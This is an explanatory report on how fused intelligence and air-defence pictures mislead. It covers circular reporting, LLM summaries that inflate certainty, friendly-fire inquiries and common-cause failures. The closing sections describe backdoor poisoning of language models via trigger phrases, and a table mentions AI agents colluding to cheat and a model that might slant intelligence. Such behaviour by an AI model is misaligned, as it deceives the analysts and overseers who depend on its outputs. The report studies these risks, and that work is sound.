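1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, which is odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent

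But suppose the agent, the ally's informant and the reporter all heard the story from the same dockworker. The second and third reports then add nothing, and only one multiplication is justified:

1/4 × 4 = 1, which is even odds, or 50 percent

This is circular reporting, and it can also hide a dissent. Suppose the satellite analyst's evidence favors refrigeration units by 4 to 1. The correct estimate falls from 50 percent back to 20, but software that has counted the dockworker three times still shows 80 percent. Three copies of one story have outweighed the only independent objection, much as Curveball's many reports outweighed the doubts about him.

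To avoid this, the software needs each report's provenance, a record of where the claim came from and every step in its processing. This record is often incomplete, because the news site may not name the dockworker and the ally may withhold its informant's identity even from partners.

Language models that read the reports directly can also mistake repetition for confirmation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally favored a government source over a social media user, but every model switched to the user's version when the same user's claim appeared twice. Attributing a single copy of the claim to two users had far less effect than repeating it did, and the models still favored the government source.

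Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Retraining one small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79 percent. The models tested were openly available, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and had to choose an answer without reasoning first. They are now several generations old, and newer systems may do better.

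### Radars that repeat one another

Sensor networks have the same problem when stations exchange estimates instead of raw measurements. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (2023) calls it "rumor propagation." *State Estimation* (2026) describes a severe form, in which two stations keep exchanging estimates and each treats the other's as new evidence.

Suppose two radars each measure how far along the coast an anchored ship is, with a typical error of 1 km. Each estimate then has a variance of 1 and a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1. The first radar receives the second's estimate and correctly adds the two precisions to get 2. The second radar receives this result and adds its own precision of 1 to get 3, which counts its own measurement twice. Further exchanges raise the calculated precision to 5, then 8, then 13.

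After ten exchanges, the precision has reached 144, which implies a typical error of about 83 meters. But neither radar has measured the ship's position again, so the real typical error is still about 730 meters. If a third radar of the same quality now reported a different position, the network would give that report less than 1 percent of the weight.

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates when nobody knows how much their errors overlap. For two estimates with variances V₁ and V₂, it chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and calculates the variance V of the result:

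1/V = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂

The ordinary formula for independent errors adds 1/V₁ and 1/V₂ in full. Here the weights sum to one, so repeated information cannot make the result look more precise. For the two radars, 1/V = w + (1 − w) = 1, and the stated error stays at 1 km however many times they exchange estimates. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with two estimates of variance 1. Cros, Amblard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* that such methods guarantee that the stated error is not too small. The guarantee assumes that the stated error of each original estimate was not too small either.

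Covariance intersection discards real information when the errors are independent. The first exchange between the radars reduced the typical error to 0.7 km, but covariance intersection would still report 1 km. The method can still benefit from combining sensors with different strengths. Suppose one radar has a typical error of 1 km along the coast and 3 km out to sea, and the other has the reverse. Covariance intersection then reports about 1.3 km in both directions, whereas the formula for independent errors gives 0.95 km. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) includes an example in which the method's error bound is very conservative.

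A version of this rule for probabilities would give the three warehouse reports a total weight of one and would produce 50 percent every time. That is correct if they all come from the dockworker, but far too cautious if three people saw the crates. Tracing the shared data would be better, but it can be cumbersome in a large network and may miss other causes of shared error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that estimates can be correlated because they use the same map or starting assumptions, and advises engineers to keep checking whether observed errors match those the system predicts.

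Covariance intersection limits false precision, but it does not record disagreement. If the two radars reported positions 10 km apart for the ship, the method could report the midpoint with a typical error of 1 km, even though neither radar had detected a ship there. The guarantee would no longer apply, because at least one radar's actual error would have to be much larger than its stated error. A user would learn of the disagreement only from a separate check for contradictions.

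### Certain of what both experts doubted

Some methods delete contradictions during the calculation. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine evidence from several sources, is the best-known case because of an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In it, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns a 99 percent probability to meningitis and 1 percent to a brain tumor. The other assigns 99 percent to concussion and 1 percent to a brain tumor. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis.

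The rule multiplies the weights that the doctors give to each diagnosis, as *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) sets out:

- meningitis: 0.99 × 0 = 0
- concussion: 0 × 0.99 = 0
- tumor: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The other 0.9999 belongs to contradictory pairs of diagnoses, such as meningitis from one doctor and concussion from the other. The rule discards these pairs and rescales what remains to add up to 1. The tumor gets 0.0001/0.0001 = 1, or complete certainty, although both doctors thought it nearly impossible. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same for any nonzero chance the doctors give the tumor, however small.

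The answer would be sensible if each doctor really could rule out the other's diagnosis, because only a tumor would remain. But an expert who says "no chance" often means "very little chance." If each doctor moved a tenth of a percentage point from their favored diagnosis to the other doctor's, the same rule would give meningitis and concussion about 48 percent each and the tumor about 5 percent. Software that rounded small probabilities down to zero before combining them could therefore produce Zadeh's result by accident.

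Defenders of the rule argue that users should check the level of conflict before trusting the result, and 0.9999 is about as high as conflict can get. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts this but objects that no theory tells users beforehand when they can trust the answer. The check would also miss a case described in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024), in which two equally reliable doctors disagree and the rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged, even when conflict is low.

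*Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) describes another rule, which treats conflicting evidence as no information. For Zadeh's patient, it would put 0.01 percent of the weight on a tumor and 99.99 percent on "don't know." This is much safer, but a reader could not tell whether the doctors disagreed or had never examined the patient. Under either rule, the software has already calculated the amount of conflict and would only need to show it.

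### Cut-offs

A map that showed every faint possibility would be unreadable, so fusion software shows only those above a probability threshold. If the threshold is 60 percent, the warehouse gets a red symbol at 94 percent and no symbol at 50. A commander can't tell from the map whether a marked site is at 61 percent or 94, or whether an unmarked one has an even chance or a remote one.

The order of the steps matters too. Each missile report alone raises the estimate only to 50 percent. If the software applied its threshold to each report before combining them, it would discard all three, even if three different people had seen the crates and the correct combined estimate was 94 percent. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar concern about tools that extract facts from reports on hackers. It predicts that automated systems will discard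 facts in which the model has low confidence, although the model may be underconfident.

The NSA has the clearest public example of a filter in use. According to The Cipher Brief, the agency's language software helps analysts sort millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant fraction. Without software, analysts would still leave most intercepts unread, so some filtering is unavoidable. Analysts can recover a wrongly rejected intercept only if the system keeps it and lets them search below the threshold.

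### What AI summaries leave out

A language model may then summarize the result for readers who will never open the records. Most published experiments on such summaries use medical, scientific and political texts, where exact wording matters much as it does in intelligence.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5 to 75 percent of the rewrites changed the original's degree of certainty. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, 20 percent of the sentences were more certain than the originals after one round and 40 percent after five. An intelligence report that passes through separate tools for translation, drafting and editing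 would go through a similar chain of rewrites.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents. When a summary or plain-language version still mentioned a condition, it kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. In about two cases in five, it made the statement definite, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia." Instructing the models to preserve uncertainty helped, but the best result was only 63 percent.

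The scale of the problem is unclear. When Belem and colleagues tested full medical reports, only 2 to 5 percent of the sentences changed in certainty. Many sentences in the reports probably contained no doubt that a model could remove, while Du and colleagues tracked only phrases that signal how certain a finding is. Reviewers judged that Du's program identified these phrases correctly 82 percent of the time. People also change the certainty of claims. Belem's group found such changes in 24 percent of published news reports of scientific findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent when the five models rewrote findings as news.

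Models can also drop other limits on a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models made broader claims than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and most of the ten overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy. A model could likewise turn "some launchers have left the base" into "the launchers have left the base."

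The loss of minority views appears smaller on average. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), models summarized 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. A specially trained model then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by no more than 0.002, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Even with an average gap this small, the summaries could have left out some opinions entirely, which would matter to a lone dissenting agency.

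Aghaebe's team found that GPT-5 and one of the Qwen models could summarize conflicting film reviews reasonably well, while others did much worse with the same method. To address this, the team merged the critics' opinions mathematically and used the model only to write up the result, which made the summaries more consistent from model to model. But the merging step selects the position that conflicts least with all the critics taken together, so readers may still get a combination of opinions that no critic held.

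Groups of AI agents can lose a correct minority view before anyone writes a summary. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examines 14,400 cases in which several agents discussed a medical question. In 5 percent, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view, and in 29 percent the agents' assigned roles distorted the conclusion. These failures were identified by an AI auditor. When checked against medical experts' judgments, it rarely missed a failure but sometimes reported one where they saw none, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

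*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviews AI tools for investigating public sources. None of the published systems it covers fully combined traceable claims, reliable confidence levels, visible disagreement between sources and review by an analyst.

The map may then show only a symbol and a short label. If Maven recalculates a symbol when users switch off a type of data, users could test how much the symbol depends on one kind of report. That test would be misleading for the warehouse, because switching off the news site would lower the estimate from 94 to 80 percent, making the remaining evidence look strong. The commander would have to switch off all three reports together to see how much the estimate depends on the dockworker, and nothing on the map would indicate a need to do that.

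### When the software reads its own output

The finished summary usually goes into an archive, where the software may find it the next time somebody asks about the warehouse. Some systems do this by design. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) presents one that stores its conclusions and retrieves them to answer later questions. This can be useful, just as analysts benefit from rereading their office's old papers.

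The software may wrongly count its own conclusion as new evidence. Suppose it correctly put the chance of missiles in the warehouse at 50 percent and wrote that the building "may hold missiles." A month later it retrieves that sentence and treats it as another report that favors missiles by 4 to 1, so its estimate rises to 80 percent. Making the same mistake with the next two summaries raises the estimate to 94 percent and then 98, though nobody has been near the warehouse since the dockworker.

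Language models could strengthen the loop in other ways. A model may change "may" to "does" when it rewrites the summary. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to favor government sources, so a model might also give more weight to a summary under an agency's name than to the news story behind it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI systems that search documents in several steps, describes how a claim invented in one step can become context for the next and grow stronger with each repetition. Asking the model to check its own work is an unreliable defense because the check relies on the same fallible judgment.

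*Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) tested a stricter filter, which stored an answer only if the retrieved documents supported it, its citations were valid and it added something new. The system stored 140 answers, compared with 500 when it stored everything. But this kind of filter doesn't check whether the documents themselves are true, so a summary of the dockworker's story could still pass.

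No public account describes this loop in a military or intelligence system. But The Cipher Brief says some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If an agency files such products alongside field reports, its fusion software could later retrieve them as evidence.

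## Shared radar tracks and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

Air defenders have relied on shared, computer-made pictures since long before language models existed. When they shoot down the wrong aircraft, an official inquiry usually follows, and some inquiries publish their findings. Those findings are therefore some of the best public evidence of how a mistake spreads through a shared picture, and of when a shared picture might have prevented a mistake.

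### How one detection reaches ten screens

A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. When several echoes fit one moving object, the computer opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position and movement. The software or an operator then adds an identity label to the track, such as friend, unknown or hostile. Much of the evidence for the label comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station, ship or aircraft sends a coded question to another aircraft, whose transponder replies. An aircraft that sends the right encrypted reply is almost certainly a friend, but one that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

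A data link, which is a coded radio network, carries the track to other units. US and allied forces mainly use Link 16. To limit duplicates, normally only the unit with the best data on an object reports it, and the others display that report.

Suppose a destroyer labels a friendly jet hostile, and nine other units display the label. A commander who calls three of them will hear "hostile" three times, but their agreement doesn't confirm the label, because only the destroyer has judged the jet. The commander would learn more by asking what each unit's own radar shows. A unit that identifies a track differently can report this in a Link 16 message, much as an intelligence agency can add a dissenting footnote to a joint assessment. But someone has to notice the difference and have time to resolve it.

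Two units sometimes report the same object under two track numbers, so the software needs a rule for merging duplicates. Suppose each of two ships measures an aircraft's position along the coast with a typical error of 1 km, and the software merges tracks less than 3 km apart. It will merge about 97 percent of true duplicates, but also two separate jets flying 2 km apart about 76 percent of the time. A limit of 1 km would reduce those false mergers to 22 percent but leave nearly half of the duplicates unmerged. Real systems also compare speed, heading and altitude, and some keep several possible matches until they receive more radar echoes.

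Merging two radar tracks by mistake can give a friendly jet the hostile label of a missile flying near it. Even a correct merger can cause trouble, because one of the two track numbers has to disappear.

### USS Vincennes and the reused number

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The Vincennes gave the airliner track number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides gave it 4131. The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, correctly merged the two tracks into one and kept the number 4131.

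According to later analyses, the number 4474 was then assigned to a descending military aircraft about 110 miles away. When the cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing, he was told that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, but Flight 655 was climbing. The Vincennes fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people aboard.

If that reconstruction is right, the answer Rogers received was accurate for the track number he gave, but by the time he asked, that number referred to a different track from the one he had first looked at.

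The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing. It blamed the mistake largely on stress and operators who unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. So the reused number is probably only part of the explanation.

IFF caused a similar confusion when an operator reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought he might have picked it up from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still reading replies from around the airport after the airliner had left. In both cases a true observation became attached to the wrong aircraft, as the satellite analyst's note could become attached to the wrong warehouse.

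Two other officers judged the aircraft more accurately. One, aboard the Vincennes, warned that it might be a commercial flight. The other, David Carlson, commanded the Sides and had the same aircraft on his radar. He later wrote that he had judged it no threat, but the Vincennes fired before he challenged its crew's assessment. The large screens in the cruiser's control room did not display altitude, so anyone who doubted a spoken report had to check the altitude on a smaller screen. Fogarty recommended adding it to the large screens.

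### The Tornado and the missing communications

Patriot is an American air-defense system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. MIT Technology Review explains that its control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The icon represented a British Tornado jet returning to its base, and the crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

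The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the work of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and the board thought that if they had waited, the jet's changing path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

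The coalition used two kinds of IFF that could have prevented this. The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted kind, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used, and the board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the codes would not have helped, because the Tornado could not have replied in either mode.

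The battery was also cut off from most of the network. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board thought a better view of the wider operation would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also thought the missing connections might have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes.

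This case weakens any simple warning against networks. The battery judged independently, using its own radar, but no one outside it was in a position to notice its mistake. A network would not necessarily have helped. The Tornado's transponder may have been silent for the entire mission, in which case other units would have needed a flight plan, or a track they had followed since takeoff, to identify the jet.

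US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that a failure of the jet's IFF transponder led the Patriot to misidentify it and that the Patriot's crew followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed on both points but also faulted the rules, the classification criteria, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes, problems that repairing transponders would not have fixed.

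### Three Patriot units that agreed

Eleven days later, several Patriot units shot down a friendly jet even though they were in contact with one another. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what happened on 2 April 2003 near Karbala, in central Iraq. A battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and decided that the battery itself was the target. According to the summary, the operators were "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile." The center ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

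The weight the second battery's agreement deserved depends on whether both were wrong for the same reason. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and a battery recognizes every missile but also mistakes one in 1,000 friendly aircraft for a missile. A single report of a missile is then right only 20 percent of the time. If the second battery's errors are independent, its agreement raises that to 99.6 percent. But if whatever fooled the first battery also fools the second half the time, its agreement raises the figure only to 33 percent.

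The error rates here are invented, but the ratio of flights to missiles is roughly what the Pentagon's advisers reported for the 2003 war. Two batteries of the same design are likely to share a weakness. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a much faster missile. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who traveled with a Patriot unit, later described screens that showed missiles where there were none. His testimony makes a shared technical fault plausible, but it is not the finding of an inquiry into this shooting.

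### What the Pentagon's advisers found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, examined these two shootings and another incident in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one. The published summary is short, and the full report is secret.

The panel found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly," as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. In the war's 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights and Patriots engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles nine times, a ratio the panel rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Even if only one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply, there would be 40 such aircraft for every missile, so a missing reply alone would be poor evidence of an enemy.

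The panel also found that the shared picture barely existed. It wrote that the communication links and the ability to match tracks from different sensors "are simply not there," although people tended to assume that Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion, and even that was sometimes weak. The three units in the F/A-18 case were therefore better connected to other Patriots than to the different kinds of radar whose data might have contradicted theirs.

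Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that traced part of the problem to twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which operators became less skilled at tracking aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to have more control.

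More control would have a drawback, because a crew that pauses to check may be too late to stop a real missile. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles did any damage.

The mistaken shootings therefore made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same rate and calls it unacceptable. There was also about one mistaken shooting per 20,000 friendly flights. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to a crew deciding whether to fire, while the second measures the risk to a pilot flying home.

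### USS Gettysburg

Despite better links, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, while the group was under attack by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had mistaken the jet, which was equipped to refuel other aircraft, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

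The Navy released its investigation a year later. The Gettysburg had arrived only four days before the shooting, and key systems had been failing for weeks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had "noticeably degraded," with regular outages, and that the carrier group had essentially not addressed repeated IFF failures. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also mentions radar problems on the E-2D, the carrier group's early-warning aircraft.

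A shift change made things worse. The Washington Times (2025) reports that new operators took over while the jets were returning to the carrier and did not know that the cruiser's IFF system was malfunctioning. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown, although "multiple data points" should have indicated that they were friendly. When an IFF system is malfunctioning, a contact may appear as unknown because of the fault rather than because of anything about the aircraft. An operator who does not know of the fault cannot allow for this, so the lack of a friendly label looks suspicious.

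The Navy's official findings put more weight on people. As Janes quotes them, the causes included too little joint training between the cruiser and the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser." Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague seems to be making a mistake. The findings also include a near miss of another jet. Defense-Aerospace describes a voice call of "Stop shooting at us" and reports that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread through command channels while the cruiser could still fire. Both airmen in the downed jet survived.

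### Kuwait, March 2026

A larger loss occurred in the war with Iran, but no explanation has been published so far. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

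It is also uncertain which weapon was used. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that one Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down all three aircraft. Central Command declined to comment on the claim. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem*, also citing the Journal, says investigators were checking whether IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the planned flight routes, and whether the two sides could communicate. The case would resemble the Tornado's if the Kuwaitis had not received the routes, and would be closer to the Gettysburg's if they had received them and fired anyway.

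### Where the errors began

| Case | Main cause | What might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Failure inside one unit; the changed track number may have added to it | The ship's own altitude data; the Sides's judgment |
| Tornado, 2003 | Missing link to the shared picture, along with broad criteria and a silent transponder | A wider picture; an IFF check after takeoff; a short delay |
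| F/A-18, 2003 | A wrong label that three linked Patriot units shared | A different kind of radar; a radio call to the aircraft |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Failure inside one unit, with unreliable links | A warning at the shift change; firmer objections on board |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established |

The categories overlap, and investigators might sort some of these cases differently. Only the F/A-18 case clearly fits the fear that a network will spread one mistake and make it look like agreement. Even in that case, the second battery made its own detection, so the units did more than repeat one label.

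Four explained accidents cannot show that shared pictures are safer than isolated units, because accidents leave better records than near misses. When a shared picture stops a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft, there may be no inquiry. Public records therefore probably understate how often sharing helps, and may also understate how often a wrong label spreads and somebody corrects it in time.

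### Checks outside the shared picture

A voice check uses different equipment from a radar track, and it can help distinguish an aircraft from a missile because a pilot can answer. The Army briefing that Government Executive reported in July 2003 called for air-defense controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft. A call to the F/A-18 could have exposed the mistake if the center had known which frequency to use and had enough time.

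The Vincennes shows how such a check can fail. The cruiser broadcast warnings, but most were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Those on the civilian emergency frequency did not make clear to the airliner's crew that the ship was addressing them. The ship had no equipment for listening to ordinary air traffic control, where it would have heard the flight's routine calls. A crew that hears no reply to a warning may take the silence as hostile even if the other side never understood the message.

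Crews have more time for checks before a crisis than during one. A Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended testing IFF with every aircraft after takeoff and adding a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's IFF before the engines started and found it working. A test in the air might have found the fault hours before the jet came within range of the battery. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would give a battery crew a reason to hesitate even if the IFF and the data link had both failed.

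### Whether sharing reduces mistakes

The best-known measurement of a shared picture covers how well pilots fight, not how well they identify aircraft. The RAND report *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues, 2005) analyzed exercises in which American F-15 fighters flew with Link 16 or with voice radio alone. Across more than 12,000 training flights, pilots with Link 16 shot down about two and a half times as many simulated enemies for each loss of their own. This is strong evidence that a shared picture helps pilots fight. It does not establish how often they would shoot at friendly aircraft, and being able to attack more quickly may also lead them to make mistakes more quickly.

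Wars provide too few cases to measure whether mistaken shootings of friendly aircraft have become less likely. At the 2003 Patriot rate of two mistakes in 41,000 flights, another war with as many flights would have about a 14 percent chance of no such shooting, even if nothing had improved. Observers would need about 61,500 flights without a mistake before the chance of such a record at the old rate fell below 5 percent.

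Exercises can supply many more cases, because organizers know which aircraft are friendly and can count every wrong label, even when nobody simulates a shot. Organizers could run the same scenario with shared labels, with shared radar data but separate labels, and with isolated units. They could then count how often each arrangement mislabeled a friendly aircraft and how often another unit noticed in time, which would directly test sharing and separate judgment. Somebody would still have to act on the results, and nobody did when exercises before 2003 exposed the faults in Mode 4.

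## What could make the whole picture wrong at once

The Patriot batteries that mistook an F/A-18 for a missile in 2003 shared a design, so the second battery's agreement may have meant little. When one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together, safety engineers call it a common-mode failure or, more broadly, a common-cause failure. They can estimate how much a shared weakness reduces the value of a backup.

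### The beta-factor model

The most widely used method is the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lecture slides. The model divides each channel's failures into those with a private cause and those with a shared cause, and β (beta) is the shared fraction. If each of two channels fails with probability p, then:

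chance that both fail = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers shared causes, which the model assumes disable both channels. The second covers private failures that happen to coincide.

If two channels each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of the failures share a cause (β = 0.1), the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.001 + 0.000081, or about once in 1,000. Adding a third channel would barely help, because all three would still fail together about once in 1,000 cases. Halving β would help more, since two channels would then fail together about once in 1,700.

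Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of a failure, such as a design error, from the coupling factor that exposes several channels to it, such as shared software, staff or procedures. Addressing either one can reduce the risk. They report that an international safety standard puts β for sensors between 1 and 10 percent, depending on the answers to 37 questions on topics such as separation and training, though critics find some of the questions ambiguous and the scores arbitrary. For rare failures, β is nearly equal to the error correlation r, which was 0.56 among strong AI models from different companies, far above the range for sensors.

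The next table lists four causes that could make a whole fused picture wrong.

| Cause | What has happened | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Stale shared data | An old address helped cause the bombing of an embassy | Whether AI fusion would make such errors more or less common |
| Deception and poisoned data | Researchers planted hidden behavior in models they had trained | An adversary doing this to a model that an intelligence agency uses |
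| Faulty update | Updates have crashed millions of computers and made a chatbot too agreeable | An update that corrupts a military picture |
| Misaligned model | AI agents that were supposed to be isolated worked together to cheat | A model that deliberately slants intelligence |

### An old address in every database

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency about 300 meters away. The headquarters was the only target the CIA picked in the 11-week campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999). The fullest public account is the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), in which its director, George Tenet,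 explained the agency's mistakes to Congress. China's government did not accept that the strike was an accident.

The CIA knew the street address of the headquarters, but the military needed coordinates. An intelligence officer tried to work them out using three maps, none of which showed the building, and a land-navigation method that gives only an approximate location. The officer picked the embassy by mistake.

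Staff then checked the coordinates against several databases to see whether any embassy, hospital or school was nearby, which could have caught the error. But every database that listed the Chinese embassy still had it at its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. American officials had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody had entered the address in the databases. Military reviewers then compared the target's coordinates with those an imagery analyst had put into the database. Tenet called this process "circular", since it could confirm only that the two entries matched.

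The databases thus amounted to one check, because they all depended on somebody recording the embassy's move. Tenet explained that they were meant to catalog targets, so staff paid little attention to buildings that nobody meant to bomb. But reviewers needed the records of those buildings to avoid hitting them. Hess (2000), in *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures*, reports that Tenet had already made the state of the intelligence databases one of his top concerns in March 1999.

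One officer did doubt the location. He had learned of the target by chance and remembered seeing, years earlier, that the headquarters was a block away. On 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory, but he left for training without managing to pass it on. When he returned on 7 May, he found the building on that night's target list. He called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. The people in Naples thought he meant the building was still a legitimate target, even if it wasn't the headquarters.

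The simplest check would have been to ask someone who had visited the embassy. Reviewers might also have stopped the strike if they had known how the first officer found the coordinates, but no one discussed the method at any of three CIA meetings on the target. AI fusion could have helped, because software that processed the 1997 report might have detected that its address for the embassy conflicted with the databases. But software that drew only on the databases would have shown the embassy in the wrong place on every screen.

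### Deception and poisoned data

An adversary can create a shared error on purpose. Suppose an army builds decoy missile launchers. If one model interprets the photographs for three agencies, the decoys have to fool only that model instead of three groups of analysts working separately. An army with a copy of the model could also test designs in advance until one worked. A different kind of sensor, or an analyst who looked at the photographs without the model's labels, might still expose the decoys.

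Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models harder to poison. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained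 a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, whereas a 0.1 percent share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave existing models backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined success, even when the clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

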